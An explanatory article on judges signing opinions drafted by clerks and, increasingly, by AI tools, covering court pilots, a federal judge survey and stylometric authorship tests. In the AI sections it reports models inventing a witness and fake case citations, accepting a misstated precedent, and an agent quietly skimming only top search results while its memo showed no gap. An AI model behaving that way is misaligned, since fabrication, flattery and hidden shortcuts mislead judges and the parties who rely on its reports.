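# Delegated Drafting and Accountability When AI Writes Court and Agency Decisions

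## How judges came to sign opinions that others drafted

A court decision gives an outcome and the reasons for it. Both are issued under a judge's name, and most readers assume that the judge wrote the text, but often someone else did. In most chambers of the United States federal appeals courts, a lawyer on the judge's staff, commonly a year or two out of law school, writes the first full draft of an opinion, and the judge corrects, approves and signs it. Dutch courts and the Court of Justice of the European Union divide the work in a similar way. Officials in government agencies have long signed papers that their staff prepared, and some judges and officials now use language models, AI systems that generate text, for part of the writing.

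The signer is the judge or official who has the legal power to make a decision and issues it in their own name. The drafter is the person or system that writes the first full text. Judges have signed opinions drafted by others for more than a century, and courts developed ways of managing this long before machines could write legal text.

### What written reasons are for

A court could once announce its decision without a written opinion. The US Supreme Court did not regularly issue written opinions until John Marshall became Chief Justice in 1801, according to *A Court of Clerks*, a law review article on the Court's staff. Expectations have changed a good deal since. Judge James Wynn of a federal appeals court told a 2014 conference that issuing written opinions is one of an appellate judge's primary roles (*Judges' Perspectives*, 2014).

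The most immediate reader of an opinion is the party who lost. Reasons let that party see why it lost and check whether the court understood its argument. An appeals court needs reasons too, because it has little to review if it sees only the result. *Writing for the Court* (2018), a guide for new clerks, warns that the documents clerks draft may be reviewed on appeal.

Later litigants are the third audience, and for them the exact wording can matter more than who won. Only the published opinions of a federal appeals court are binding precedent (Varsava 2024). A company might win its appeal because the other side filed in the wrong court, or because the judges adopt a new test for the whole field. The company may not care which, but the difference matters a lot to everyone who later litigates the same point. The political scientist Todd Peppers has argued that at the Supreme Court the clerk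 often chooses between such grounds after the Justice has decided who wins, so a drafter can shape the law without changing the outcome.

Most appellate decisions never become precedent. McAlister reports in *Downright Indifference* that nearly 90 percent of the work of the federal appeals courts now ends in unpublished decisions, which are often short and perfunctory. These must still explain the result to the losing party, but judges are less involved in the wording. Alex Kozinski, then a Ninth Circuit judge, wrote in 2004 that any nuance in such a text probably did not reflect the views of the three judges on the panel, and that citing it as if it did was "a particularly subtle and insidious form of fraud."

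### The people behind the signature

Judges and courts employ lawyers called law clerks to research cases and, often, to draft opinions. A federal appeals judge usually has four clerks. Trial judges have heavier caseloads but generally only two. Staff attorneys do similar work for the whole court rather than for one judge, and they tend to get the cases that receive the least attention from judges. In at least one federal appeals court, they draft the short opinions in many appeals by people who have no lawyer. The staff attorney sends the draft to the three judges on the panel and then defends it in front of them. Judges and staff attorneys who take part call these sessions at least as rigorous as oral argument in cases with lawyers, according to the American Academy of Appellate Lawyers (2015).

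The clerk's influence begins before anyone drafts an opinion. Ahead of oral argument, the clerk reads the briefs and the record and writes a bench memo, which sets out the facts, the issues and the law, and sometimes recommends a result. David Stras, then a justice of the Minnesota Supreme Court and a former US Supreme Court clerk, estimated that a clerk there writes about twenty of these a year, at fifteen to twenty pages each. *Secret Agents* (Stras 2014) relies only on public information, since clerks owe their judges confidentiality. In some federal appeals circuits, each chambers prepares its own memo. In others, one clerk's memo goes to the whole panel, as the legal news site Above the Law describes, so a single junior lawyer frames the case for all three judges.

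After argument, the judges vote, and one of them takes on the opinion. If that judge delegates the writing, he or she tells a clerk the outcome and gives some guidance on how to reach it, and the clerk writes a draft for the judge to revise. The other judges on the panel then comment, often with help from their own clerks.

### From secretary to first drafter

The practice began with Horace Gray, who joined the Supreme Court in 1882 and hired a young Harvard graduate, Thomas Russell, at his own expense. Gray called such assistants secretaries, but they argued cases through with him, did research, and even prepared first drafts of opinions, according to *Judicial Assistants or Junior Judges* (Oldfather and Peppers, 2015). Gray's use of them was unusual. In 1886 Congress agreed to pay for a stenographer for each Justice, and under Chief Justice Edward White (1910–1921) most Justices employed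 private secretaries who did mainly clerical work and often stayed for many years, according to an abstract in beSpacific's *'Lost' Clerks of the White Court Era*.

According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Court Officers and Staff*, Congress funded "law clerks" for the Supreme Court in 1919, for appeals judges in 1930 and for trial judges in 1936. At first there were only 35 for all the country's trial judges, and until 1959 a trial judge had to get a certificate of need to hire one. For much of this period the clerks researched, checked citations and ran errands. A man who clerked for Justice Harlan Fiske Stone in the 1926 term recalled almost sixty years later that he did a great deal of research and never drafted an opinion as such. Justice Louis Brandeis supposedly said the public respected the Court because the Justices did their own work.

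The change to clerk drafting came mostly after 1960, when appellate caseloads began to climb. Judge Ben Duniway of the Ninth Circuit told a federal commission in 1973 that when he joined the court in 1961, he had time to go back to the trial record, pull books off the shelf, write his own opinions, and sometimes put his feet on the desk and think. He said things were now quite different.

People usually quote figures for this shift from David Lat's *How Should a Judge Be* (2016). Lat, a former Ninth Circuit clerk who founded Above the Law, reports that the judges of that circuit wrote most of their own opinions in 1976, and that by 2013 about 95 percent of surveyed federal judges assigned the drafting to clerks. He also reports that an appeals judge's caseload had grown 600 percent since 1960, which taken literally is a sevenfold increase.

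The 1976 finding comes from *Law Clerks and the Judicial Process* (Oakley and Thompson, 1980), which drew on interviews with 63 judges. They sat on four kinds of court in California and the western states, so only some were Ninth Circuit judges. The other two figures come from *Surgeons or Scribes* (Peppers, Giles and Tainer-Parkins, 2014), which surveyed only appeals judges, so "federal judges" is too broad. Lat's footnote for the 95 percent figure cites page 326 of Oakley and Thompson's book, apparently by mistake, since the book has 192 pages.

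The two findings about drafting also measure different things, since one is about how many opinions the judges wrote and the other about how many judges delegate. A judge who wrote three opinions in five and gave the other two to clerks would fit both. The findings therefore don't show how much the share of clerk-drafted opinions rose, and reading them as a fall from "most" to 5 percent goes too far. It is much less doubtful that the share rose. Duniway's testimony suggests that it did, as do Mitu Gulati and Richard Posner's interviews decades later, in which most of the appeals judges regarded the judge who does all the writing as a relic.

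Workload explains a good part of this. Judge Beverly Martin of the Eleventh Circuit calculated that in one recent year each active judge on her court took part in an average of 723 decisions on the merits, or about two a day. Because three judges share each case, each judge's share of the writing is about 240 opinions, less those that staff attorneys take, which is still a heavy load. Judge Diane Sykes of the Seventh Circuit called reliance on clerks "a genie we're not going to put back in the bottle." Judge Kermit Lipez of the First Circuit said he could do the work without clerks, but his opinions would be much shorter, more conclusory and less grounded in the record. If he is right, clerks have changed what opinions contain as well as who writes them, and the long, heavily documented opinions that lawyers now expect depend partly on someone other than the judge having time to write them.

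Caseload can't fully explain why clerks draft opinions, however. The Supreme Court chooses its own cases, and it heard 120 to 150 a year in the later twentieth century but only 75 to 87 by 2014. Each Justice had two clerks before 1970, three from that year and four from 1974, and still has four. The Court does receive more than 7,000 petitions a year asking it to hear cases, and clerks write memos on nearly all of them. That work may justify the number of clerks, but it doesn't explain why they also write the opinions. Once judges have clerks and see colleagues using theirs to draft opinions, the practice seems to become routine.

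### Three ways to run a chambers

Judges seldom describe their methods, even to each other. Gulati, a law professor, and Posner, then a judge on the Seventh Circuit, interviewed 75 federal appeals judges, most of them by telephone. Their 2016 paper, *The Management of Staff by Federal Court of Appeals Judges*, sorts the judges' accounts into three models.

In the editing model, which they treat as standard, the judge tells a clerk how the case should come out and gives some direction on the argument. The clerk then writes a draft, and the judge edits it. In the authoring model, the judge writes the draft, and the clerk criticises it, suggests changes and researches points that need more work. The judge then revises the draft and may ask the clerk for more. In the delegating model, a senior clerk, often one who has stayed for years, does part of the work of supervising the other clerks, and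 the judge edits the drafts that the senior clerk passes on.

Lat reduces the three types of judge to two, because the delegating judge also edits what clerks have written. A writer judge writes the first draft, and an editor judge revises someone else's. Posner was a writer judge and thought editing was a poor substitute, while Lat defends the editor judge as a chief executive who makes the decisions that count. The simpler division is more useful for thinking about machines, but it hides the fact that a delegating judge may know the drafter's work mainly through an intermediary, which puts two people between the judge and the record.

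Any such classification depends on what judges chose to tell an interviewer, and one of these interviewers had a known preference, though he and Gulati declined to recommend a model. Actual practice is also messier than the categories. Dane (2020) points out in *Law Clerks* that some judges rework a clerk's text intensely and others barely touch it, that a judge's habits can shift over a career, and that drafts may pass back and forth until nobody could say who wrote which sentences. Dane, who clerked for Justice William Brennan, calls the practice close to an open secret. He had once written of Brennan's clerks, "We usually drafted his opinions, and he made few changes." The line did not appear in the published version of that reminiscence, and Dane printed it only twenty years later. He says former clerks prefer to say that they "worked on" a case.

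### Clerks who leave and clerks who stay

The American pattern depends on turnover among law clerks. Most come from law school or a year or two of practice and leave after a short term. Karl Llewellyn, a leading mid-century legal scholar, thought this was the system's best feature because each new clerk brought the judge three years' worth of current law-school thinking. Turnover also keeps the hierarchy clear, since a 26-year-old clerk on a one-year contract is plainly subordinate to the judge.

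Short-term clerks start out inexperienced. Judge Donald Molloy, a federal trial judge in Montana, interviewed 26 trial and magistrate judges who had all switched between short-term and long-term clerks. Molloy (2019), in *Designated Hitters, Pinch Hitters, and Bat Boys*, reports that every one of them believed in an "August Effect," a dip in reliability when new clerks start. These judges are not a representative sample of the bench, but they have worked with both kinds of clerk. To avoid this turnover, some American judges keep "career" clerks, though in 2007 a committee of the federal judiciary recommended no more than one per judge.

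Long-serving clerks are normal in the Netherlands, where the court employs them, regularly on permanent contracts, in a pool that serves all the judges. Judges in the administrative law divisions, which hear disputes between citizens and the state, leave most of the drafting to the clerks, who co-sign the judgments. Mascini and Holvast (2023) explain in *Does Delegation of Drafting Duties to Law Clerks Result in Judgments That …* that some routes to the Dutch bench require only a few years of legal experience, so a clerk can easily have more than the judge.

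The same reversal occurs at the EU's Court of Justice, where the judges' legal assistants, the référendaires, often stay in the post for their whole careers. One insider told Mathilde Cohen that some référendaires with 20 to 25 years in the job no longer accept edits. The judge sends corrections, the draft comes back without them, and the judge trusts the référendaire too much to notice. This is a single anonymous account and may describe only a handful of people. Japan's Supreme Court goes further and uses mid-career judges as its clerks.

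The drafter's experience affects how the signer keeps control. Mascini and Holvast contrast US Supreme Court Justices, who manage the risk of delegation largely by choosing clerks who share their outlook, with Dutch administrative judges, who don't try to influence hiring and rely on day-to-day work with the clerk. How much influence a Dutch judge allows depends mainly on the judge's confidence in the clerk's professionalism, and also on whether the judge thinks delegation brings more benefit than risk. In both systems, the signer is judging a person who has read the file and whom the signer can question about it.

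Judges select their law clerks and train them over a year in chambers. Judges and agency officials don't select or train a language model this way, and one model can draft for thousands of them at once. If a judge may sign a clerk's draft because the judge directed and checked the work, do direction and checking also justify signing a draft that no person wrote?

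## How an AI draft enters a decision

A judge can use a language model in a case well before anyone writes a ruling. *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) describes the routine of Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas with more than twenty years on the bench. Rodriguez illustrated his routine with a hypothetical age discrimination case in which one side asks for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial.

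### From upload to signature

A summary judgment motion can come with volumes of evidence, such as transcripts of sworn witness interviews. Rodriguez uploads all of it, and the tool returns a timeline of the case and each side's claims. He says the tool immediately produces a chronology that would take his clerks between half an hour and an hour.

A judge's first picture of the facts may come from an AI summary, even though summarizing looks like clerical work. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which one judge gave a second-hand account, from a colleague, of a transcript summary that included a witness who had never testified. A judge can catch that error by searching the transcript for the witness, but if a summary leaves out a witness who did testify, nothing in it prompts anyone to check.

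Next, Rodriguez asks the tool about the case file. He might ask which statements appear discriminatory, where the plaintiff's argument is weak, or what to ask the lawyers at the hearing. Christopher Patterson, chief judge of a Florida trial court, asks his tool whether the law cited in the parties' filings is still valid. Judges told Wu that most of these tools link to the cases they cite, so a judge can read them.

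Questions that a model drafts for a hearing tend to follow the lawyers' emphasis. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, gave a model the briefs and main precedents in a federal appeal and asked it for questions the judges might ask. The questions were good enough that an audience at a judicial conference split over which of two questions a human had written. But an issue that took up half the briefs also took up about half the questions, whereas judges often use a hearing to probe what the parties avoided. A judge who prepared only from such a list would give each issue the weight the lawyers gave it.

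The judge then decides the case. Rodriguez sometimes has the model draft the ruling, but only after he has settled on the judgment and only in areas of law he knows well. Patterson and Samantha Jessner, a Los Angeles judge, also use AI to help draft rulings and orders. The judges treat the draft much like the templates courts already keep for routine orders. Patterson adds facts, case law and findings to it, which he says is always faster than starting from scratch. By signing, the judge adopts the text, and words drafted by someone or something else become the court's official decision.

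AI-written text can also enter a decision through a judge's staff. One judge in the survey wrote that law clerks were the main users of AI tools, and others didn't know whether their staff used them. Two federal judges who had to correct error-ridden rulings in 2025 attributed the errors to a clerk and an intern who had used AI. A judge who doesn't know that staff used AI believes the draft is a clerk's own prose when a machine wrote some of it.

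### Deciding before the draft or after it

Rodriguez follows the old editing model, in which the judge picks the outcome before getting a draft, except that AI writes the draft. Other early users describe the same order. The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* reports on 13 one-hour interviews with state and federal judges in ten states, held in October and November 2025. All 13 used AI, but the researchers picked judges known as early adopters, so the study can't show how common that use is. Some had tried drafting opinions with AI, but only after deciding the case independently, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. All 13 agreed that judges must remain the decision-makers.

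Several interviewees compared the tool to a judicial intern and gave it only questions whose general answer they already knew. A judge who knows the answer can spot mistakes quickly instead of having to check everything. Several interviewees had stopped using AI for legal research because checking its work took up the time it saved. If the same holds for drafting, a model helps most with rulings the judge could have written easily, which fits the limit Rodriguez sets for himself.

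A judge can also read a draft that proposes an outcome before deciding. At a luncheon in 2026, two senior colleagues told some Los Angeles judges that an AI tool might one day help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, according to LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*. The act lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as tainted by racial bias. As one judge who was there understood it, the tool would generate a tentative decision for the judge to consider. That judge feared that courts would treat the tentative decision as a reference point and "get stuck to that initial analysis." Court officials deny any such plan, although a spokesperson confirmed that the contract permits it.

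Reading a proposed answer before deciding isn't new for judges, since some clerks' bench memos recommend a result. A judge who decides before reading an AI draft can compare the two and notice if the draft supports a different result or gives bad arguments for the right one. If the judge reads the draft before deciding, it may provide their first view of the case.

In practice the two orders overlap. Rodriguez has seen the model's chronology, and perhaps its list of weak points in the plaintiff's case, before he decides anything. He says he does his own preparation and that the tool is "just an extra set of eyes." A less careful judge could skip the record, decide first, and still rely on the model's version of the facts. Outsiders can't see which order a judge followed. The evidence that judges decide first comes from judges' own accounts, and those who talk to reporters and researchers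 about AI are probably among the more careful.

In March 2025, Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, issued a resolution that bars judges from asking generative AI what they should decide and requires a person to review AI-generated text before it goes into a decision. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes these rules. Isabela Ferrari, a federal judge in Rio de Janeiro, sat on the working group that drafted the resolution.

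### Tools that courts have bought or built

The Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing an AI tool called Learned Hand in February 2026. Six judges and their research attorneys use it, mainly to research law, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings, the provisional decisions that California judges often issue before a hearing. The tool combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It can condense hundreds of pages of filings and draws on samples of the judge's work, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). Shlomo Klapper, a former federal appeals court clerk, founded the company that makes it and wants every judge and staff attorney to have an "AI clerk." The contract is worth about $314,000, and the pilot is due to last a year. For now, the court has limited it to certain civil motions.

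Neighbouring Riverside County pays $10,000 for a smaller test of Learned Hand. Seven attorneys on the court's staff use the tool, mostly to draft research memos. The court says it doesn't use the tool for tentative rulings. The company told Wu that trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court also use it.

Officials' accounts of the Los Angeles pilot are hard to reconcile. The court's executive officer described judges using the tool to help draft tentative rulings. A spokesperson said the court is testing it on motions already decided, separately from live cases, and is months if not years from putting such a tool into service. Both could be true if the judges are redrafting old rulings, but the contract also allows tests on live cases, and neither county would tell reporters whether the parties know. The Los Angeles court says it holds the tool to the standards it applies to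 law clerks and research attorneys, but it hasn't explained how it measures that. As of May 2026, the company had not published the results of its own tests for accuracy and bias.

Emails between Klapper and Riverside officials show where such a tool might be used next. Klapper proposed starting with one common civil motion and then expanding quickly. For criminal cases, the court suggested those with "the largest paper records," such as parole revocations and petitions from prisoners sentenced to death. Those files take the longest to read, which makes AI help appealing but would also make it hardest for a judge to check what the model had left out.

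Brazil's courts have gone further, under more pressure. The country has about 80 million pending cases, and its judges issue an average of nine decisions per working day, according to Ferrari, in *Brazilian Choices in Regulating Generative AI*. Several courts have built their own tools:

- Assis, at the Rio de Janeiro state court, works inside the court's case management system. A judge can ask it for a draft decision or a legal summary based on the case file and earlier rulings.
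- Logos helps prepare draft rulings at the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for non-constitutional matters.
- Maria, at the Supreme Court, drafts summaries and headnotes, the short digests at the top of a Brazilian judgment, for the justices to edit and approve.
- ChatJT serves the labour courts. It can search all their decisions and also has access to the files of current cases.

ChatJT started in March 2025, and by that November it had more than 26,000 users and over a million conversations, or roughly five per user per month. Users had also built nearly 17,000 custom assistants for particular tasks and shared 429 of them with colleagues. The three most popular assistants search case law, summarise legal material and write headnotes, which suggests that much of the tool's use is for work around a decision rather than for writing its reasons. These figures don't show how many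 decisions began as a ChatJT draft.

Brazilian judges can also pay for a commercial chatbot themselves when their court offers no tool, if they complete training and accept full responsibility for the result. Either way, the court's system must keep an internal record of the use. Ferrari routinely uses generative AI for grammar and restructuring text, and occasionally for brainstorming.

Chinese courts have been using drafting software for longer, and there the software often produces an answer before the judge does. Caseloads have grown about thirtyfold since 1978, while the number of judges has only tripled. In a system introduced in 2015, a judge uploads a complaint or a hearing record, and the software finds similar past judgments. It can also suggest an outcome, calculate an expected sentence and generate a draft judgment. A court system in Hangzhou called Xiao Zhi 3.0 summarises disputes,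 evaluates evidence and drafts documents. In one widely publicised case, it handled a dispute from start to finish in under half an hour.

In 2024 the Supreme People's Court added FaXin, a national legal model with a database of 320 million documents and other entries. According to Ferrari and colleagues, FaXin alerts supervisors whenever a judge's decision departs from its recommendation, and the record counts in the judge's performance review. These judges read its recommendation before deciding and have a career reason to agree with it. This differs greatly from Rodriguez's practice, although in both cases the judge signs a machine's draft. The account rests on secondary literature, however, and Ferrari and colleagues say it is unclear how many Chinese decisions involve AI. Studies of an older system for criminal cases in Shanghai found that courts used it mostly for simple, high-volume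 cases.

### How many federal judges draft with AI

An estimate for the United States has a better basis. Jaitley and colleagues listed 1,738 active federal judges and drew a random sample of 502, about 29 percent of each of four types of judge. They sent out the questionnaire in early December 2025 and closed it on December 19. Rodriguez is a co-author, but only the researchers at Northwestern University could see how each judge had answered.

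The survey received 112 replies, a response rate of 22.3 percent. The rate was highest among bankruptcy judges, at 33.7 percent, followed by district judges at 23.6 percent and magistrate judges, who handle much of the preliminary work in federal trial courts, at 18.1 percent. Only six of 51 appeals judges replied, so the survey provides almost no information about AI use in their chambers, even though most of what researchers know about clerk-written opinions concerns appeals judges.

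Random sampling doesn't prevent bias from the 390 judges who didn't respond. Judges who use AI may have been more interested in answering, or more reluctant to admit using it even anonymously. Jaitley and colleagues say they can't tell which effect was stronger.

About 38 percent of respondents had never used any of the twelve listed AI tools in their work. Roughly 20 percent used one rarely, another 20 percent monthly, and 22 percent weekly or daily. Asked later what they used AI for, 51 percent answered that they didn't use it in their work. Fifteen judges said first that they used a listed tool and then that they didn't use AI. Some may have forgotten, and others may not count the AI features built into a legal database.

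The answers about specific tasks come from 110 judges, who could tick as many tasks as applied. The numbers of judges in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

| What judges use AI for | Share | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% | 33 |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% | 17 |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases, such as letters | 7.3% | 8 |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% | 5 |
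| Editing documents filed in cases | 2.7% | 3 |
| Drafting documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions | 1.8% | 2 |
| Making decisions | 1.8% | 2 |

Two judges out of 110 is a very small number to generalize from. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the true share could be from about 0.2 to 6.4 percent, or between a handful of federal judges and a little over a hundred. The survey also has a combined category, "draft and edit documents," at 16.4 percent, but this includes letters, emails and articles, so it is not a measure of AI-written rulings.

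Two judges also ticked "make decisions," which all 13 judges in the interview study had ruled out. The questionnaire didn't define the phrase, so they may have had scheduling or other minor matters in mind.

The figure for drafting almost certainly understates how often AI text reaches an order, because it covers only what judges do themselves. Judges reported somewhat more use by their staff in every category except preparing questions for hearings and making decisions. They may not know what their staff do. One judge wrote that a clerk had finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for its own version. Ten of the 11 cases the tool cited were fake.

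A third of the judges allow AI in chambers, 20 percent formally forbid it, 18 percent discourage it, and 24 percent have no official policy. Several of those who allow it wrote that it may not write rulings. One wrote, "We make the decision. We write the opinions." Another encourages the use of AI but has a firm rule against it generating the content of orders or opinions.

By these accounts, few federal judges used AI to draft rulings at the end of 2025, but many used it for research. The survey is now a year old and leaves out state judges, who make up most American judges and include those testing Learned Hand.

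### The clerk and the model as drafters

Many judges who draft with AI aren't choosing between a model and a clerk. The judges in Wu's study stressed AI's value in courts where a judge has no team of clerks, and one judge in the survey had nobody else in chambers. Without AI, a judge in that position would have to write the ruling alone or issue a shorter one. Where a judge does have a clerk, the clerk may be the one using the model. Still, the arguments that made clerk drafting acceptable were based on a particular kind of drafter, and a model differs from that drafter in several ways.

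A clerk's bad habits affect one judge's cases until the clerk leaves, but a model's tendencies can affect thousands of rulings at once. Brazil's labour courts see this as an advantage and designed ChatJT partly to make rulings more consistent with precedent. A shared model can also repeat the same error across many rulings. If a trial court and the court that hears its appeals relied on the same model, both could miss the same point, and the appeal would be a weaker check than it looks.

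Clerks personally owe their judge confidentiality, but when a judge uses a model, confidentiality depends on a contract with a company, and a judge who uses a personal account has only the consumer terms. Ho and Martin point out that switching off training on one's conversations doesn't stop the company from keeping them, for example so that staff can review them for abuse. They raise the possibility that an AI company with a case before a judge could read that judge's earlier prompts and adjust its legal strategy. They don't claim that this has happened, but AI companies are in court often enough for the risk to matter. They propose a testing environment run by the judiciary, with contracts that restrict what the companies may keep.

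A clerk who thinks the judge has misread a precedent can say so, although one on a one-year contract may hesitate. When Ho and Martin had a model answer questions from the oral argument in a case about TikTok, one question misstated what an earlier case had decided, and the model accepted the misstatement and reasoned from it. This is only one example, but it is worrying for a judge who decides first and then asks for a draft, because the draft may repeat the judge's own mistake in polished prose. A judge can ask a model to attack a decision, and one judge in the survey thought AI might be useful for proposing other legal conclusions once chambers had reached its answer. But the judge has to think of asking, and a challenge may matter most when the judge feels no need for one.

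Clerks also risk losing their jobs. One judge wrote that citing an invented case was a firing offence in chambers, and another said that AI use would probably lead to dismissal. A model has no job or reputation to lose, so the threat of dismissal can only deter the people who use it.

The model's one advantage in this comparison is that it can leave a detailed record of how it worked. Ho and Martin asked an AI agent, a model that can search and use other software by itself, to examine the roughly 88,800 public comments on a federal agency's withdrawal of its environmental regulations. In 18 minutes the agent found the docket, worked through more than 500,000 words of comments and wrote a memo with precise citations. Its log showed that it had opened only the top ten results of each search, apparently to save money, so it could have missed an objection that only one group had raised. A hurried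 clerk might take the same shortcut and leave no record of it, though the judge could ask the clerk how the search was done. A judge who read only the agent's memo would have had no reason to suspect a gap.

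## How researchers detect who wrote an opinion

Chambers seldom disclose who drafted an opinion, so researchers search the published text for habits of wording that differ between writers. Statisticians call this stylometry. Its best-known success came in 1964, when Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace concluded that James Madison rather than Alexander Hamilton had probably written the disputed Federalist Papers.

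### Why small words identify a writer

Many of the words in an opinion depend on the case. An opinion about the sale of a racehorse will contain "stallion" and "foal" whoever writes it. Function words, such as "the", "of", "which" and "but", appear in texts on every subject, and writers use them at different rates without much thought. One lawyer writes "the rule that applies" and another "the rule which applies", and over thousands of words these differences become large enough to measure.

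Rosenthal and Yoon (2011), in *Detecting Multiple Authorship of United States Supreme Court Legal Decisions*, used 63 of the 70 function words on Mosteller and Wallace's list, dropping seven that are rare in Supreme Court opinions, such as "upon" and "shall". They also tried sentence length, paragraph length and punctuation, which added little.

Researchers who had no writing samples from the clerks couldn't match an opinion to a particular drafter, so they measured how much a justice's opinions differ from one another. A justice who writes everything should use function words at fairly steady rates, while one who signs drafts by four clerks who are replaced every year should show more variation.

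### Turning word counts into a score

Suppose "which" makes up 0.6 percent of all the words in a justice's opinions. A 1,000-word opinion should then contain six of them. The score compares this expected count with the actual count, for every function word in every opinion. It squares each gap and divides it by the expected count. All the remaining words go into one extra category, which gets the same treatment. The total, divided by what chance alone would produce, is the variability score V:

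V = [sum of (actual − expected)² ÷ expected] ÷ [63 × (K − 1)]

Here K is the number of opinions and 63 is the number of function words. A writer who picked words at random, at fixed rates, would score about 1. Rosenthal and Yoon checked this by generating 200 random documents of 2,000 words each, repeated the test ten times, and got an average score of 1.005.

This toy example shows the arithmetic for two function words and three opinions. Each cell gives the actual count, with the expected count in brackets.

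| Opinion | Length | "the" | "which" | All other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 60 (70) | 10 (6) | 930 (924) |
| B | 1,000 | 80 (70) | 2 (6) | 918 (924) |
| C | 2,000 | 140 (140) | 12 (12) | 1,848 (1,848) |

For "the", opinions A and B each differ from the expected count of 70 by 10, so each adds 10² ÷ 70, or 1.43. For "which", each differs from the expected count of 6 by 4, so each adds 4² ÷ 6, or 2.67. The other words add 0.04 twice, and opinion C adds nothing. The sum is 8.27. With two function words and three opinions, the divisor is 2 × (3 − 1) = 4, so V is 2.07. The gap of 4 in "which" adds more than the gap of 10 in "the" because 4 is a much larger share of 6 than 10 is of 70. With so little text, chance alone would produce a score this high about 8 percent of the time. Real calculations use far more text.

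### The justices' scores

For majority opinions from 1991 to 2009, Anthony Kennedy scored 4.12 and Antonin Scalia 3.13. This matches accounts from people who knew the Court, who said that Scalia did much of his own writing and Kennedy relied more on clerks. To check that the gap didn't depend on a few unusual opinions, Rosenthal and Yoon drew 100 opinions at random from each justice, computed both scores, and repeated this 1,000 times. Kennedy's score was higher in more than 99.99 percent of the possible pairings.

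Rosenthal and Yoon (2011), in *Judicial Ghostwriting*, then scored justices from the Court's whole history. Oliver Wendell Holmes, who gave his clerks only minor tasks such as checking citations, had the lowest score, 1.78. Sandra Day O'Connor had the highest, 3.85. For comparison, they scored two judges from a federal appeals court who wrote their own opinions, Richard Posner (2.60) and Frank Easterbrook (2.42). Both scored below every justice then on the Court. The Court's scores were low and fairly stable until 1950 and have risen steadily since, as clerks took on more of the drafting.

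Inferring clerks' involvement from variation in style can fail in several ways, most of which Rosenthal and Yoon acknowledge. A justice may edit clerks' drafts until they sound alike, or clerks may imitate the justice well. One of Justice William Brennan's early clerks said that Brennan let him and his fellow clerk, Richard Posner, draft opinions because they could imitate his style. Thurgood Marshall had a reputation for leaving the writing to his clerks, yet he scored 3.33, hardly more than Brennan's 3.23.

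Some people also write unevenly. Rosenthal and Yoon tested the score on books, and mixing two authors usually raised it. But *War and Peace* by itself scored 2.68, higher than any of the ten pairs they made from five other novels. *The Communist Manifesto*, which has two authors, scored 1.81, about the same as John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* at 1.80.

### Longer opinions score higher

Rosenthal and Yoon wanted a measure that didn't depend on the length of the opinions. V has that property only for the imaginary writer who picks words at random. Doubling every number in the toy example's table leaves the justice's rates of "the" and "which" unchanged, so the style is the same. But each gap doubles and its square quadruples, while the expected count only doubles, so V rises from 2.07 to 4.13. In real writing, greater length increases the part of V that comes from genuine differences in wording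 but not the part that comes from chance.

This matters for the historical trend because opinions have become much longer. Under Chief Justice Taft in the 1920s, the average majority opinion had 1,851 words and the Court scored 2.59. Under Earl Warren the figures were 2,766 words and 2.92, and under John Roberts, up to 2009, they were 4,261 words and 3.59. In Rosenthal and Yoon's figures, the correlation between average length and score across the nine chief justices from Edward White to Roberts is 0.99. Longer opinions may therefore explain most of the rise in scores since 1950.

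The comparisons between individual judges have the same problem. Posner's and Easterbrook's opinions averaged 2,714 and 2,400 words, while most of the justices they outdid averaged around 4,000 or more. Kennedy's opinions were longer than Scalia's, and a rough correction for length removes a little over a third of the gap between them. The rest probably reflects style.

Clerks might be the reason opinions got longer, in which case length would be evidence of their drafting. Ryan Black and James Spriggs tested this by counting the words in 26,715 majority opinions issued between 1791 and 2005. According to *A Quantitative Analysis of Writing Style on the U.S. Supreme Court* (Carlson, Livermore and Rockmore, 2016), opinions were longer in the era when clerks drafted, but the clerks' role explained nothing once Black and Spriggs controlled for the general growth in length over time.

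Function words are more reliable for telling two justices apart, because that test uses rates rather than raw counts. Rosenthal and Yoon trained a simple model on the signed opinions of two justices, held one opinion back, and had the model assign it to one of them. For the justices who sat together from 1994 to 2005, the model was at least 70 percent accurate in 68 of 72 comparisons. It recognised Stephen Breyer's opinions 94 percent of the time when the alternative was Ruth Bader Ginsburg, but Clarence Thomas's only 40 percent of the time when the alternative was O'Connor, which is worse than chance. Li and colleagues applied a similar approach to the Court's unsigned opinions. Carlson and colleagues report that these models were right more than 75 percent of the time on opinions whose author was known.

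A model trained on the opinions a justice has signed learns the style of all that text, including whatever the clerks drafted. It can identify which chambers an unsigned opinion probably came from, but not who in those chambers wrote it.

### Tests with known drafters

Researchers rarely know who wrote the first draft. Wahlbeck, Spriggs and Sigelman (2002), in *Ghostwriters on the court?*, came close by using the first drafts that Marshall and Lewis Powell circulated to their colleagues in the 1985 term. The sample covered 71 opinions and nine clerks. Powell's records showed which clerks had worked on which opinion. For Marshall, the researchers assumed that the clerk who wrote the bench memo also drafted the opinion.

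Researchers measured eight features of each draft, including the average length of words and sentences, the number of footnotes, and the share of words that appear only once. Clerks' individual styles were detectable in both chambers, but more clearly in Marshall's. This difference is expected, since Powell and several clerks worked on each of his opinions, while Marshall reputedly delegated most of the writing. The V scores for the two justices' published opinions are nearly the same, at 3.33 and 3.22.

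Wahlbeck and colleagues also found clerks' styles easier to detect in concurrences and dissents than in majority opinions. Rosenthal and Yoon, by contrast, found lower V scores in the dissents of Kennedy, Scalia and John Paul Stevens and took this as a sign that justices delegate less of their dissents. But dissents are shorter, which by itself lowers V. If Wahlbeck and colleagues are right, clerks may have the most influence on the opinions that appear, from their V scores, to be the least delegated.

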